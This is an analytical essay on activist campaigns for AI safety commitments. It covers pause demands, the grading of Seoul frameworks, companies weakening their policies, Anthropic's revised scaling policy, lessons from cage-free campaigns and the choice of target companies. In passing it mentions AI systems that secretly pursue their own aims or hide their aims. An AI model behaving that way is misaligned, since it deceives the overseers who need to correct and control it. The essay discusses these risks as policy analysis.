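Supporters of a large demand argue that it can work even if nobody grants it, by changing what counts as moderate. An executive who opposes every limit might look reasonable when campaigners want only a test report, but less so when the public is seriously discussing a halt. Outside evaluators and limits on the speed of development would then become the compromise. Sociologists have found that a movement's more extreme groups can either increase or reduce support for its moderates.

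Opinion within the industry has moved. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all labs to pause the training of their most advanced systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Musk, who then founded xAI, according to Dawn. The labs did not pause. Three years later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both say that the industry must pace itself, and Anthropic's Amodei presents this as the sensible alternative to a pause. This is roughly what one would expect if the demand for a halt had made slowing down look moderate, but it is equally what one would expect if the executives had become frightened of their own models, which is closer to the reason they give.

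Even if the campaigners moved the middle ground, they may not have moved it far. If "pacing" comes to mean what Ball described, companies could satisfy moderate opinion while developing AI faster than they do now. Musk's case is also a reason for caution about the conditional promise, since he called for a pause in 2023 and still started a new competitor.

The conditional demand is much less open to the objection that it leaves companies nothing to concede, because a chief executive could agree to it tomorrow. But the promise might never take effect. Campaigners could strengthen it by asking each company to publish what evidence would convince it that its rivals had stopped, whom it would accept as a judge, and what would end the pause. Companies could write these terms down without halting training, though it would take staff time, and Anthropic has already acknowledged that somebody has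 to settle most of them.

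## Whether vague demands produce vague promises

Some people want campaigners to start by settling on a specific demand. They expect a vague demand to produce a vague promise, and a vague promise to change little. Either expectation could be wrong. If campaigners tell a company to "act responsibly", it might still promise four weeks of outside testing before every release. A company that makes that promise might then skip the tests.

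OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon suggests that a demand's wording can shape the promise, since OpenAI made its largest change where its critics had been most specific. The Seoul commitments allow a broader test because many companies signed the same text, which was specific on some points and vague on others. It set a date for publishing a safety framework but let each company decide what level of risk was intolerable.

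### What the Seoul signatories published

Nine days after the deadline of 10 February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) announced grades for the sixteen original signatories, based on how good each company's policy was on paper and, where there was evidence, whether the company followed it. Ten companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, while the rest apparently had. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-, and six companies received an F. A company could therefore do everything it had agreed to at Seoul and still earn a mediocre grade.

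Companies seem to have found it easier to name dangers than to set thresholds for them. The Midas Project credited many companies, including OpenAI and Google, with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own or hide their aims, but it found the thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies. A company can show that it has considered a danger by listing it, but the Seoul text doesn't specify how exact a threshold has to be.

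That December, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, made a more detailed assessment for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored all twelve published frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best provision on each criterion would have scored 51%.

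These scores cannot show whether the policies improved after February, because the two organisations used different criteria. But both ranked Anthropic first, and both found that companies were weak at defining how much risk they would accept. In December every company scored below 25% on this, and most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Nine of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how they would decide whether to develop or release a model, which suggests that companies find it easier to promise a decision procedure than a limit.

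The rankings depend on what the scorers look at. SaferAI put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third.

Several companies' frameworks repeat some of the Seoul text's loose wording, using "as appropriate" or something like it in their passages on pausing development. This fits the idea that vague demands produce vague promises, but the companies' reluctance could explain both the demand and the promises, since they might have refused to sign anything stricter. Companies responding to the same text also wrote frameworks that scored anywhere from 8% to 34%, so a vague demand doesn't prevent a company from making a better promise.

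A precise promise may also be easy to make for a company that never expects to keep it. Companies outside the five leading developers got the highest score on 24 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find ambitious documents easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. For example, a developer whose models are years from helping anyone build a weapon gives up very little by promising to halt if a model ever does.

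### How companies changed their wording

Two companies rewrote their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, and both weakened several provisions.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside specialists would test its safeguards by attacking them | It "may" give such specialists unredacted publications |
| xAI | It would notify law enforcement immediately | It "may notify" law enforcement |
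| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, such as doubling its 2020–2024 pace | A threshold with no figure |
| Google DeepMind | It would update its safety arguments through further testing | It "may" update them if it considers this necessary |
| Google DeepMind | No provision for comparing its risks with competitors' | It may justify a release by how little risk it adds to what competitors already pose |

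The researchers found no clear justification for these changes, though they caution that a company might weaken its public wording without changing what it does. xAI's case is more worrying. Its draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. xAI also released Grok 4 without a safety report, breaking a commitment to share its test results. Outsiders could notice the problem with the thresholds only because the draft had been specific.

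### How many cage-free pledges companies kept

Farm animal campaigners have more experience with promises that have deadlines. According to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*, companies had made over 2,750 cage-free commitments worldwide by September 2025 and had implemented about 1,400 of them. Some of the rest were not yet due, because 1,116 of the commitments had a deadline at the end of 2025. With less than four months to go, companies reported fulfilling 175 of these (16%) and making some progress on another 298 (27%). They reported no progress on the other 643 (58%).

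If both sets of figures come from the same records, companies had already implemented about three quarters of the commitments with other deadlines. The companies that found the change easiest may have chosen earlier dates.

Animal groups track these promises in public databases such as Chicken Watch and annual reports such as EggTrack. The figures count commitments, and one company can make several. Progress figures also depend on what companies choose to report, so some companies that reported nothing may have switched without announcing it or planned to switch at the last moment. But Animal Charity Evaluators thought companies would probably miss many of the deadlines.

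This is a disappointing result for a demand that was close to ideal. Anyone can understand it, and an inspector can see whether a barn has cages. Yet a deadline and a clear test were evidently not enough to make companies report their progress, let alone finish on time.

About 150 million fewer American, European and British hens live in cages than a decade ago, and Animal Charity Evaluators describes companies' cage-free promises as a major contributor. Campaigners also know which promises remain unfulfilled, so they can return to those companies. Nobody could calculate a fulfilment rate for the promise AI companies made in Seoul to keep risks tolerable, because the companies never agreed on what would count as keeping it.

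### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to make an unusually definite promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risks at acceptable levels. It also listed capabilities that would require stronger safeguards, including the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

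The promise was less firm than it looked, because Anthropic decided for itself what was acceptable and had not yet defined the safeguards that its most dangerous future models would need. The promise also had an escape clause, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The clause was in a footnote, and many people still thought the promise was binding.

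Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes about these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The recommendations include security strong enough to stop foreign states from stealing a model that could automate AI research.

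Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model in only two situations:

1. It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
2. It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

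Neither applies if Anthropic is in a close race with a careless competitor, the situation that people who march for a pause fear most. In April Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other cases too. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing", but outsiders cannot check how strongly it has considered doing so.

Anthropic's main reason was that a company pausing alone would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's objection to unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Williams and Freund, the company also argued that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because doing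 so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Finally, Anthropic considered it too rigid to list the precise safeguards for future models in advance.

The argument about competitors is reasonable, and each company in a prisoner's dilemma continues for the same reason. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it withdrew an untested promise. The point about thresholds applies to any promise that a company enforces against itself. It is a good argument for letting somebody else decide when a model has reached a threshold, but Anthropic kept that decision.

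In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They preferred that the company be honest about what it would do rather than make a promise it would not keep, but they complained that it was still largely "grading its own homework".

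Because the promise was precise, the retreat was easy to see, and Stop the AI Race used it against Anthropic. If Anthropic had promised only to "take risks seriously", it could have done as it liked without ever changing the wording. But the precise wording did not give anyone outside the company the power to stop the change. Anthropic's board approves revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that the company set up.

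### What makes a promise last

When a promise becomes expensive, a company can keep it, break it quietly or rewrite it. Let c be the cost of keeping it, d the chance that outsiders would notice a breach, L what the company would lose if they did, and w the cost of openly weakening the promise. Keeping it makes financial sense only if

c < dL and c < w

Suppose the imaginary developer has promised outside tests that would cost $100 million. Being caught skipping them would cost it $400 million, and announcing a weaker policy would cost $60 million in bad publicity. If the promise is vague and outsiders have a one in ten chance of noticing a breach, skipping the tests costs $40 million on average, so the developer skips them. If more precise wording raises the chance to one in two, skipping them costs $200 million on average, so the developer announces the weaker policy instead. The public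 still doesn't get the tests, although the precise wording has prevented a secret breach.

Campaigners can easily include a deadline in their demand. A company can still ignore a date, but it can't reinterpret one, so everyone knows when it is late. Anthropic's promise to pause depended instead on its models reaching a threshold, which the company could reinterpret. It replaced its thresholds for automated research with a new one in February 2026, then revised that one in April and July. In July it decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

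Campaigners can check whether a company has published a framework, but they cannot see whether it ran its tests properly, so they have to press it to admit an outside reviewer. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it follows its policy, but the review covers procedures and "not substantive outcomes". Its 2026 policy also allows outside reviewers to publish criticism of its risk reports. This was an advance, because in December 2025 Stelling and colleagues had found no company that promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. But such a review is compulsory only if Anthropic concludes that a model has reached its threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information. Anthropic says the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request one since April.

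A campaign can threaten a company with the loss of customers and staff, but it has to maintain that threat until the promise falls due, which might be years later. A law can keep a penalty in place after the campaign ends. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A three-month halt would cost the imaginary developer as much as 5,000 of the maximum fines. Fining companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write weaker ones. Anthropic now keeps a separate document for its legal obligations, so the fines may not apply to the policy that used to contain the promise to pause.

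If competitors have to make the same sacrifice, c falls. Campaigners can try to win the same promise from one company after another, but a single important rival could refuse, perhaps one in a country where the campaigners have no supporters. A law binds every company within its reach, including those that never promised anything. Under the EU's AI Act, developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets specified criteria. Some American states have passed cage-free laws, and Animal Charity Evaluators thinks company campaigns can probably make such laws easier to pass.

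A campaign can therefore set a deadline by itself, sometimes get an outside checker, and impose a penalty for as long as its supporters stay interested. For an expensive promise such as a pause, it will probably need a law that binds the company's rivals, and that law must be worded precisely enough to enforce.

### Whether a vague promise is still worth winning

Campaigners might accept a vague promise because later campaigners can hold the company to it, as PauseAI tried to do with Google DeepMind. Legislators can also use such promises. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic's policy and the eleven similar ones that followed were a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The policies had many gaps, but they gave lawmakers a type of document to require. If campaigners had insisted on exact safeguards in 2023, they might have won nothing for lawmakers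 to build on.

But the company benefits from a vague promise immediately, while the campaigners have to wait. Supporters may think they have won and lose interest, and the company may have rewritten the promise by the time anyone tries to enforce it. The Midas Project's Jimmy Pham warned of companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they fail to keep. Some signatories did not keep even the clearest promise in the Seoul text. By December 2025, at least six had still not published a framework, according to Stelling and colleagues.

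A vague promise is most useful to later campaigners if at least one part of it is easy to check. PauseAI could point to a missing report, but it could do little with the Seoul clause on intolerable risk, because Google had the right to choose its own threshold. Campaigners who can win only a general promise could therefore ask the company to set a date for publishing exact terms. The company might still miss the date or publish weak terms, but everyone could see that it had.

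## Which company to target

Campaigners can win a well-worded demand and still achieve little if the company they chose hardly matters. They may win nothing at all if it can afford to ignore them. Most choices of target come down to four questions:

1. How dangerous is the company's work?
2. How far does it lag behind its peers on safety?
3. How vulnerable is it, given what the campaign could cost it and what the demand would cost it?
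4. Would other companies follow if it conceded?

The companies that are easiest to pressure are often not the ones whose concessions would matter most. The developers with the most capable models also tend to be the richest, so they can hold out longest. A company that lags behind its rivals on safety is easy to criticise, but its concession only brings it up to a standard they already meet, so they don't have to change anything. A concession by a leader might raise the standard for everyone, but campaigners will find it harder to shame a company that already does more than its rivals. Anthropic, for example, came first in both of the 2025 assessments of companies' safety policies, and it also builds some of the most capable models.

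The demand also limits which companies campaigners can target. A demand to publish a safety policy only makes sense for companies without one, and a demand to stop training frontier models only makes sense for companies that train them. PauseAI chose Google DeepMind for its 2025 protest because Google had signed a promise that PauseAI could accuse it of breaking.

### Scoring three companies

The table scores three hypothetical companies out of 10 on the four criteria, and a higher score means a better target. Aster is a rich developer with the most capable models and a fairly good safety record. Birch trains models that are nearly as capable and publishes almost nothing about their safety. Cedar is a startup that builds software agents on other companies' models and has no safety policy.

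| | Danger | Lag | Vulnerability | Influence on others | Total, first weights | Total, second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | 9 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| Birch | 7 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Cedar | 4 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 4.4 | 7.8 |

The first set of weights might suit an established group that cares most about the danger from the best models. It gives 50% to danger, 30% to influence and 10% each to lag and vulnerability, which puts Aster first. The second set might suit a new group that badly needs a victory. It gives 50% to vulnerability, 30% to lag and 10% each to danger and influence, which puts Cedar first.

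Adding up scores can mislead because a high danger score can offset a low vulnerability score, even though a target's danger matters little if the campaign has no chance of winning. It is better to multiply the chance of winning by what a victory would achieve. Suppose a concession would remove 100 units of risk at Aster and the companies that copied it, 40 at Birch and 5 at Cedar, and the chances of winning are 5%, 20% and 60%. The expected gains are then 5, 8 and 3 units, so the best target is Birch, which neither set of weights put first.

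The best target changes again when the cost of each campaign is included. Suppose a campaign would cost $5 million against Aster, $2 million against Birch and $500,000 against Cedar. Each million dollars would then buy 1 unit at Aster, 4 at Birch and 6 at Cedar. A group with only $500,000 should start with Cedar. A group with $2 million should choose Birch, unless it can find two more companies like Cedar.

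### The campaign against Cognition

The Midas Project reasoned much like the new group when it chose Cognition as its first major target in 2024. Cognition had started only in late 2023 but had already raised hundreds of millions of dollars, at a valuation of $2 billion. Its coding agent, Devin, can browse the web and write and run code. The Midas Project thought that a company selling such an agent should at least assess its risks before release. It complained that Cognition had not answered its emails and, unlike nearly all leading AI companies, had published no safety policy.

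The campaign demanded a policy from Cognition that met the industry's standard and was based on testing the company's systems for dangers. The group asked supporters to sign a petition, share the campaign on social media and ask Cognition how it would make sure its product was safe. It also had volunteers email and call people with influence over the company.

Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, gave three reasons when a reader asked why it had picked Cognition. He thought that the company's products were risky, that it lagged far behind on safety, and that it was too small to ignore a campaign. These are the first three criteria. He did not claim that other companies would follow Cognition, and they would have had little reason to, since the campaign was asking Cognition to catch up with them.

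The reader thought that campaigners should concentrate on companies that train foundation models, the large general models on which other products run. As far as the reader knew, Cognition was a "wrapper", which built tools around other companies' models and perhaps gave them a little extra training, with less than about 1% of the computing power that the original training had used. The reader offered three arguments for giving wrappers a low priority:

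1. Much of the risk from AI systems that secretly pursue their own aims comes from developers using their own models internally, to do AI research.
2. Developers will want to build their own research agents, so companies like Cognition will probably sell themselves to a larger company or fade away. The reader allowed that the campaign might still be useful if somebody bought Cognition.
3. It is unclear whether faster progress on the tools around a model makes AI more or less safe.

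Johnston basically agreed that the foundation model developers mattered more, and said his group was doing some smaller-scale work on them, especially OpenAI. But they are some of the biggest companies in the world, and he expected that winning against a bigger target would take more resources, so he wanted to build supporters and a reputation first. Animal groups had done something similar, starting with local restaurants that served foie gras and working up to McDonald's over its eggs. He admitted AI campaigners had less time, and said he would like to scale up quickly.

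The reply is convincing only if a victory over Cognition would have made a victory over OpenAI much more likely. A local restaurant and McDonald's can make the same kind of change, because both buy food from suppliers and can buy something else. Cognition could have restricted what Devin could do and monitored it for misuse, but it had little control over how the underlying models were trained. A win there would have taught the group more about running a campaign than about getting a developer to change its models.

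Johnston said that the group planned to continue until it won. A search found no announcement of a victory and no safety policy of the kind the campaign demanded, though either may exist. Cognition made Devin generally available in December 2024. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) sets rules for people who use its products and includes a notice that the company may monitor their use to enforce the rules. The policy addresses misuse, which was one of the campaign's concerns, but it covers customers' conduct rather than testing of the agent, and nothing connects it to the campaign.

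Cognition was still updating those rules in January 2026, so the reader's prediction that such companies would fade away had not come true in its case. It has also launched a version of its service for the US government, to modernise defence and civilian software. If the product was risky in 2024, Cognition has probably become a more important target since, although campaigners may now find it harder to influence.

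### Whom campaigners choose in other industries

Cognition was an unusual choice, because few members of the public had heard of it. *Through the mud or in the boardroom*, by Eesley, DeCelles and Lenox, cites earlier studies which found that activists tend to target large, visible, consumer-oriented companies.

Two of those three researchers, Lenox and Eesley, had studied environmental campaigns before. In *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (2009), they modeled a campaign to predict how a company's observable features would affect whether activists targeted it and how it responded. They tested the predictions on campaigns against American companies between 1988 and 2003. Later researchers cite the study as evidence that companies in polluting industries attract more campaigns. If so, the danger of a company's work does matter to campaigners, at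 least when they choose an industry.

Studying how activists choose targets together with how companies respond avoids the common mistake of assuming that campaigns would have succeeded as often against the companies activists left alone. If activists pick companies they expect to give in, a high success rate is partly due to choosing well.

Tim Bartley and Curtis Child studied which companies activists targeted within a single industry. They followed 151 large American clothing, textile and footwear companies from 1993 to 2000, during the campaigns against sweatshops. They used 1,467 articles from two trade journals to record whether outside groups had tried to change each company's labour practices in each year, through protests, leaflets, lawsuits or similar means. Trade journals were a better source than newspapers, which had covered only a quarter of the targeted companies in 1994 and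 half in 1996. Activists targeted 26.5% of the companies at least once, and most of those in more than one year.

Bartley and Child then estimated how each feature of a company affected its odds of becoming a target in a given year, holding other features constant.

| Feature | How they measured it | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total assets | Higher for larger companies |
| Brand | A place on an advertising magazine's lists of top advertisers or brand successes | More than doubled |
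| Business reputation | An above-average score among *Fortune*'s most admired companies | Multiplied by nearly 2.5 |
| Links to good causes | A charitable foundation, or a place in an index for ethical investors | No significant effect |
| Past campaigns | Whether activists had targeted it before | Higher |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a company had a 10% chance of becoming a target, an otherwise identical company with a good reputation would therefore have a chance of about 22%.

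A company's features mattered most in combination. Activists were almost certain to target a large company with a prominent brand and a good reputation, according to Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014). Neither contact with shoppers nor being among the first companies to move production abroad made a clear difference by itself.

A company's conduct had less to do with whether activists targeted it than one might expect. Tultex, a sportswear company, had clothes sewn in a dark, cramped Mexican factory. Wages and hours there were similar to those at a nearby factory that made jeans for Liz Claiborne. Activists scrutinised Liz Claiborne over its Central American suppliers but left Tultex alone. Liz Claiborne was well regarded in the business world, while Tultex did little to promote its brands and was heading for bankruptcy.

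For an AI campaign, the obvious equivalent of Liz Claiborne is OpenAI, since far more people know ChatGPT than know most other developers' products. Campaigners have good reason to pick famous companies, because a company needs a reputation before they can damage it. But a little-known developer could take greater risks without attracting a campaign. This is perhaps less of a problem in AI than in clothing. Bartley and Child thought that poor working conditions were so widespread that activists could have justified many different targets, so other factors determined which companies they chose. By contrast, only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so campaigners who care about those models have few targets to choose from.

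### Which targets concede

A famous company may be easy to criticise and still refuse to change. The sweatshop study explains which companies activists targeted, but not which ones gave in. *How does “naming and shaming” by Social Movements influence corporations?* (2014) describes an earlier paper by Bartley and Child on how the same campaigns affected companies' sales, share prices and reputations. They found that campaigns could do damage in some circumstances, but a company can be harmed without conceding anything.

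Boston College's *What drives firm response to stakeholders?* reports that companies have responded more to groups with greater financial assets and to requests that the public seems to consider legitimate. They were also more likely to respond well when a group targeted several companies at once. This may be a reason for campaigners to press two or three rivals with the same demand, since each then has less to fear from conceding. But a poor group may not be able to afford to target several companies, and the first finding suggests that companies already take poor groups less seriously.

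Choosing a company for its visible brand carries a risk, because a company that cares a great deal about its image may respond by changing how it presents itself instead of its practices. *Organizational Responses to Public and Private Politics* (Hiatt, Grandy and Lee, 2015) examined how American oil companies responded to climate activists between 1982 and 2010. Protests against the companies led them to change how they presented themselves to outsiders, while congressional hearings led them to adopt new practices. The study covers only one industry, and the demands on it were very expensive to meet.

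Some theorists argue against targeting vulnerable companies. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lambert-Mogiliansky (2022), in *Radical Activism and Self-regulation*, model activists who use civil disobedience to force companies to meet high environmental standards. In their model, the activists should target the companies that pollute most and are least vulnerable. A plausible reason is that a vulnerable company will often give in to the threat of a blockade, so activists should save actual blockades for companies that won't give in to a threat.

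That advice suits a group whose threats companies already believe. Few companies had reason to fear The Midas Project in 2024, when it announced its first major campaign, so it could not have counted on threats alone to win over the weaker ones. A group can start with a small company and still be consistent with the model, as long as it later moves on to hard targets.

### Companies that already do more than their rivals

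Campaigners also disagree about whether to press a company that has made some progress but not enough. Johnston wrote *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* after a campaign against frontier safety policies ran advertisements quoting AI companies' leaders on the possibility of catastrophe. He thought it was good that the leaders spoke openly and that their companies published safety policies, even inadequate ones. If campaigners used the statements and policies against the companies, he argued, executives would say less and companies would publish less. The public and legislators might also scrutinise the companies that admitted the danger instead of the ones that kept quiet. He still understood why campaigners wanted to use the quotations, since most people would be astonished to learn what AI researchers believe.

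For example, suppose that the imaginary developer with $20 billion of yearly sales could publish a frank but incomplete account of its safety tests for $5 million, and that it expects criticism to cost it $20 million if it publishes nothing. If campaigners ease off after this partial step and the expected cost of criticism falls to $8 million, publishing costs $13 million in all, $7 million less than staying silent, so the company should publish. If campaigners instead quote the account in their advertisements and the expected cost of criticism rises to $30 million, the company should stay silent even if the account cost nothing to write.

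Johnston preferred the approach of animal advocacy groups. When the restaurant chain Popeyes promised better treatment of chickens, Mercy For Animals publicly commended it. The group wanted to show Popeyes and its competitors that progress would bring praise and falling behind would bring pressure, though it presumably didn't think the promise had ended animal abuse in the company's supply chain. Johnston compared this to a repeated game in which each of two players should cooperate as long as the other does.

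One reader, who mostly shared Johnston's view, replied with what he took to be the campaign's reasoning. If a company's leaders put the chance of an existential catastrophe within 10 or 20 years at 10% or more, the public ought to know. People would then naturally ask why the leaders were building the technology at all. The reader thought it was fair for people to object to the gap between what the leaders believed and what they did. In the terms of Johnston's game, the companies had already stopped cooperating when they scaled up models they knew might be deadly.

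Johnston and the campaigners judge the company by different standards. Johnston compares it with its rivals, and by that standard it deserves some credit for admitting the danger. The campaigners compare it with how it would behave if it acted on its own warnings, which makes its conduct look worse because it has admitted the danger. Both can be right, but Johnston's point about incentives holds even if the criticism is fair, because a company can respond only to the pressure it faces.

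Some evidence supports companies' fear of being punished for progress. *Sorting through Corporate Protest Tactics*, a strategy+business article, describes research which found that conceding to activists made a company more likely to face further action, but only boycotts and the most extreme protests. Earlier concessions to investors could protect a company from less confrontational tactics. Bartley and Child, however, found no sign that links to good causes alone made a company a target, although one activist of the time said that hypocrites were more interesting than ordinary wrongdoers.

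Another reader told Johnston that there was almost no risk of AI leaders going quiet, because others would take over the public debate if they did. So far this prediction has held up fairly well. In September 2026 Gary Marcus used an Anthropic employee's estimate of the chance of human extinction to argue for a boycott, the tactic Johnston had warned about. Anthropic's chief executive still published a second long essay on the dangers of AI that November. But nobody can count the warnings that executives considered giving and then withheld. Companies may also become less candid in written policies more readily than in interviews. Anthropic complained that its old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a threshold. It was objecting to the burden of its own rules, not to campaigners, but the incentive to disclose less was the same.

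Campaigners can reduce the problem by criticising a company's actions without using its disclosures against it. For instance, they could attack Anthropic for training more powerful models while telling the public that a rival that discloses nothing is worse. This takes some discipline, because a chief executive's own warning is much more effective in an advertisement than a rival's failure to disclose anything.

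### Whether harsh critics help moderates

The same reader argued that harsh criticism does no damage as long as other groups give praise, and that extreme activism makes moderate campaigners' work easier. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for how a movement's extreme groups affect support for its moderate ones. Johnston accepted that extreme action on an issue might make small reforms more acceptable to the public, but he saw no reason to think that attacking a particular reform made it more likely. In his experience of cage-free campaigns, activists who called cage-free eggs a scam had only strengthened the myth that the change was meaningless, although evidence showed that it cut the hours hens spent suffering by nearly half. The reader withdrew his comment.

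*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in all. Earlier studies of real movements had given mixed results, partly because cause and effect are hard to separate. For example, a group might turn to violence because a moderate rival is already winning public support.

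In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups. The researchers described the first group as having either a moderate aim (better conditions on farms and less meat-eating) or a radical one (an end to all use of animals for food). They independently varied its tactics, which were either moderate, such as peaceful marches, or radical, such as blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks in blood and entrails. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it. The second experiment used a similar design with climate groups and 1,656 people. Its radical activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

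| | After reading about moderate tactics | After reading about radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the moderate animal group (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

Radical tactics helped the moderate group in both experiments, apparently by making it look less radical in comparison. The differences were statistically significant but small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. The radical group lost support, and participants' views on wider matters, such as climate policy, did not change.

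A radical aim had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. Many of the harshest critics of AI have radical aims but use peaceful tactics. These results suggest that PauseAI's demand for a pause would do little to increase support for a group that asks only for outside testing. Stop AI's blockades are closer to the radical tactics in the experiments, though still much milder than throwing stones.

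The experiments also don't answer Johnston's objection. He worried that radicals would attack the moderate group or call its proposals a scam, and the radicals in the experiments did neither. Simpson and colleagues add that their method may have favoured a positive result, because participants read about the two groups one straight after the other. Opponents of a real movement could also persuade the public that its radicals and moderates are the same people. Moderates may be able to prevent this by keeping their distance from radicals, as PauseAI's American branch did when its leader threw out the founders of Stop AI for wanting to break the law.

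Neither experiment studied people who run companies. Public support can help moderates threaten sales or win over legislators, but a four-point rise in a survey may be too small for managers to notice. Unlike the participants, managers also have to consider whether the radicals would keep disrupting the company after it met the moderates' demand. Some managers would concede anyway, to isolate the radicals.

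## Whose pressure moves an AI company

After choosing a target, campaigners have to decide whose help to seek. Customers, employees, investors and regulators can each take something different from an AI company, and some can act much faster than others.

### Business customers

One reader doubted that The Midas Project could move a company that sells to other businesses, because animal campaigns seemed to have influenced only companies that sell to the public. The reader also thought AI companies worried less than food companies about their public image, and more about losing staff or facing new rules. On this view, campaigners should spend more of their effort on employees, policymakers and investors.

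Tyler Johnston replied to a reader with the example of foodservice providers. He said each has relatively few customers, so losing a hospital's multi-million-dollar contract is a serious threat. The hospital cares how its supplier treats animals partly because its patients do. Johnston later added figures from Chicken Watch, which listed 586 commitments from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors, and the reader accepted the correction.

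The figures are weaker evidence than the foodservice example. Johnston acknowledged that some of the manufacturers sell to shoppers under their own brands. Even Perdue Farms, his example of a clear business-to-business company, sells chicken under its own name in supermarkets. A count of promises also leaves out the companies that refused. But the foodservice providers show that a company that doesn't deal with the public can still give in to a campaign.

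Whether this applies to AI depends on who is buying. A university's students may object to its suppliers, and the petition against Edinburgh's OpenAI contract relied on such objections. A bank that uses a model to check its software has no comparable group, since its customers will probably never know which model it uses. Changing AI supplier may also be harder than changing caterers, because a company that has built its software around one developer's models may have to rewrite and retest it. Companies that already buy from two developers can switch more easily.

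Single contracts are also small relative to a developer's sales. If the imaginary developer with $20 billion of yearly sales lost a customer who pays $1 million a year, it would lose 0.005% of its sales. Campaigners would need 200 such customers to reach 1%. One contract cannot have meant much to the biggest foodservice companies either, but they could switch eggs at little cost. Business customers are therefore best suited to pressing for demands that cost developers little, particularly ones a lawyer could write into a contract, such as a test report before each release or prompt notice of security incidents. They are unlikely to support a pause, because many are paying for models that keep improving.

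Some customers want fewer safeguards, as the Pentagon did when it pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and weapons.

### Consumers

Consumers can act within a day, as they did when ChatGPT uninstalls quadrupled during the QuitGPT boycott. But each of them withholds very little money. At $20 a month, about 830,000 subscribers would have to leave for a year to cost the imaginary developer 1% of its sales. Free users withhold even less when they leave, and the company saves the cost of serving them.

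A boycott can hurt a company's reputation more than its subscription revenue, especially if it embarrasses the company's staff or business customers. Boycotts work best against a single decision that people can understand quickly and the company can reverse quickly. Consumers would struggle to enforce a demand for four weeks of outside testing, because they cannot tell whether the tests were any good and may have lost interest by the next release.

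### Employees

The reader's suggestion about employees has better support, because OpenAI once gave in to its staff within a week of a damaging news report. On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox reported on the agreement OpenAI gave to departing employees. According to the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, it banned them from ever criticising the company, or from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

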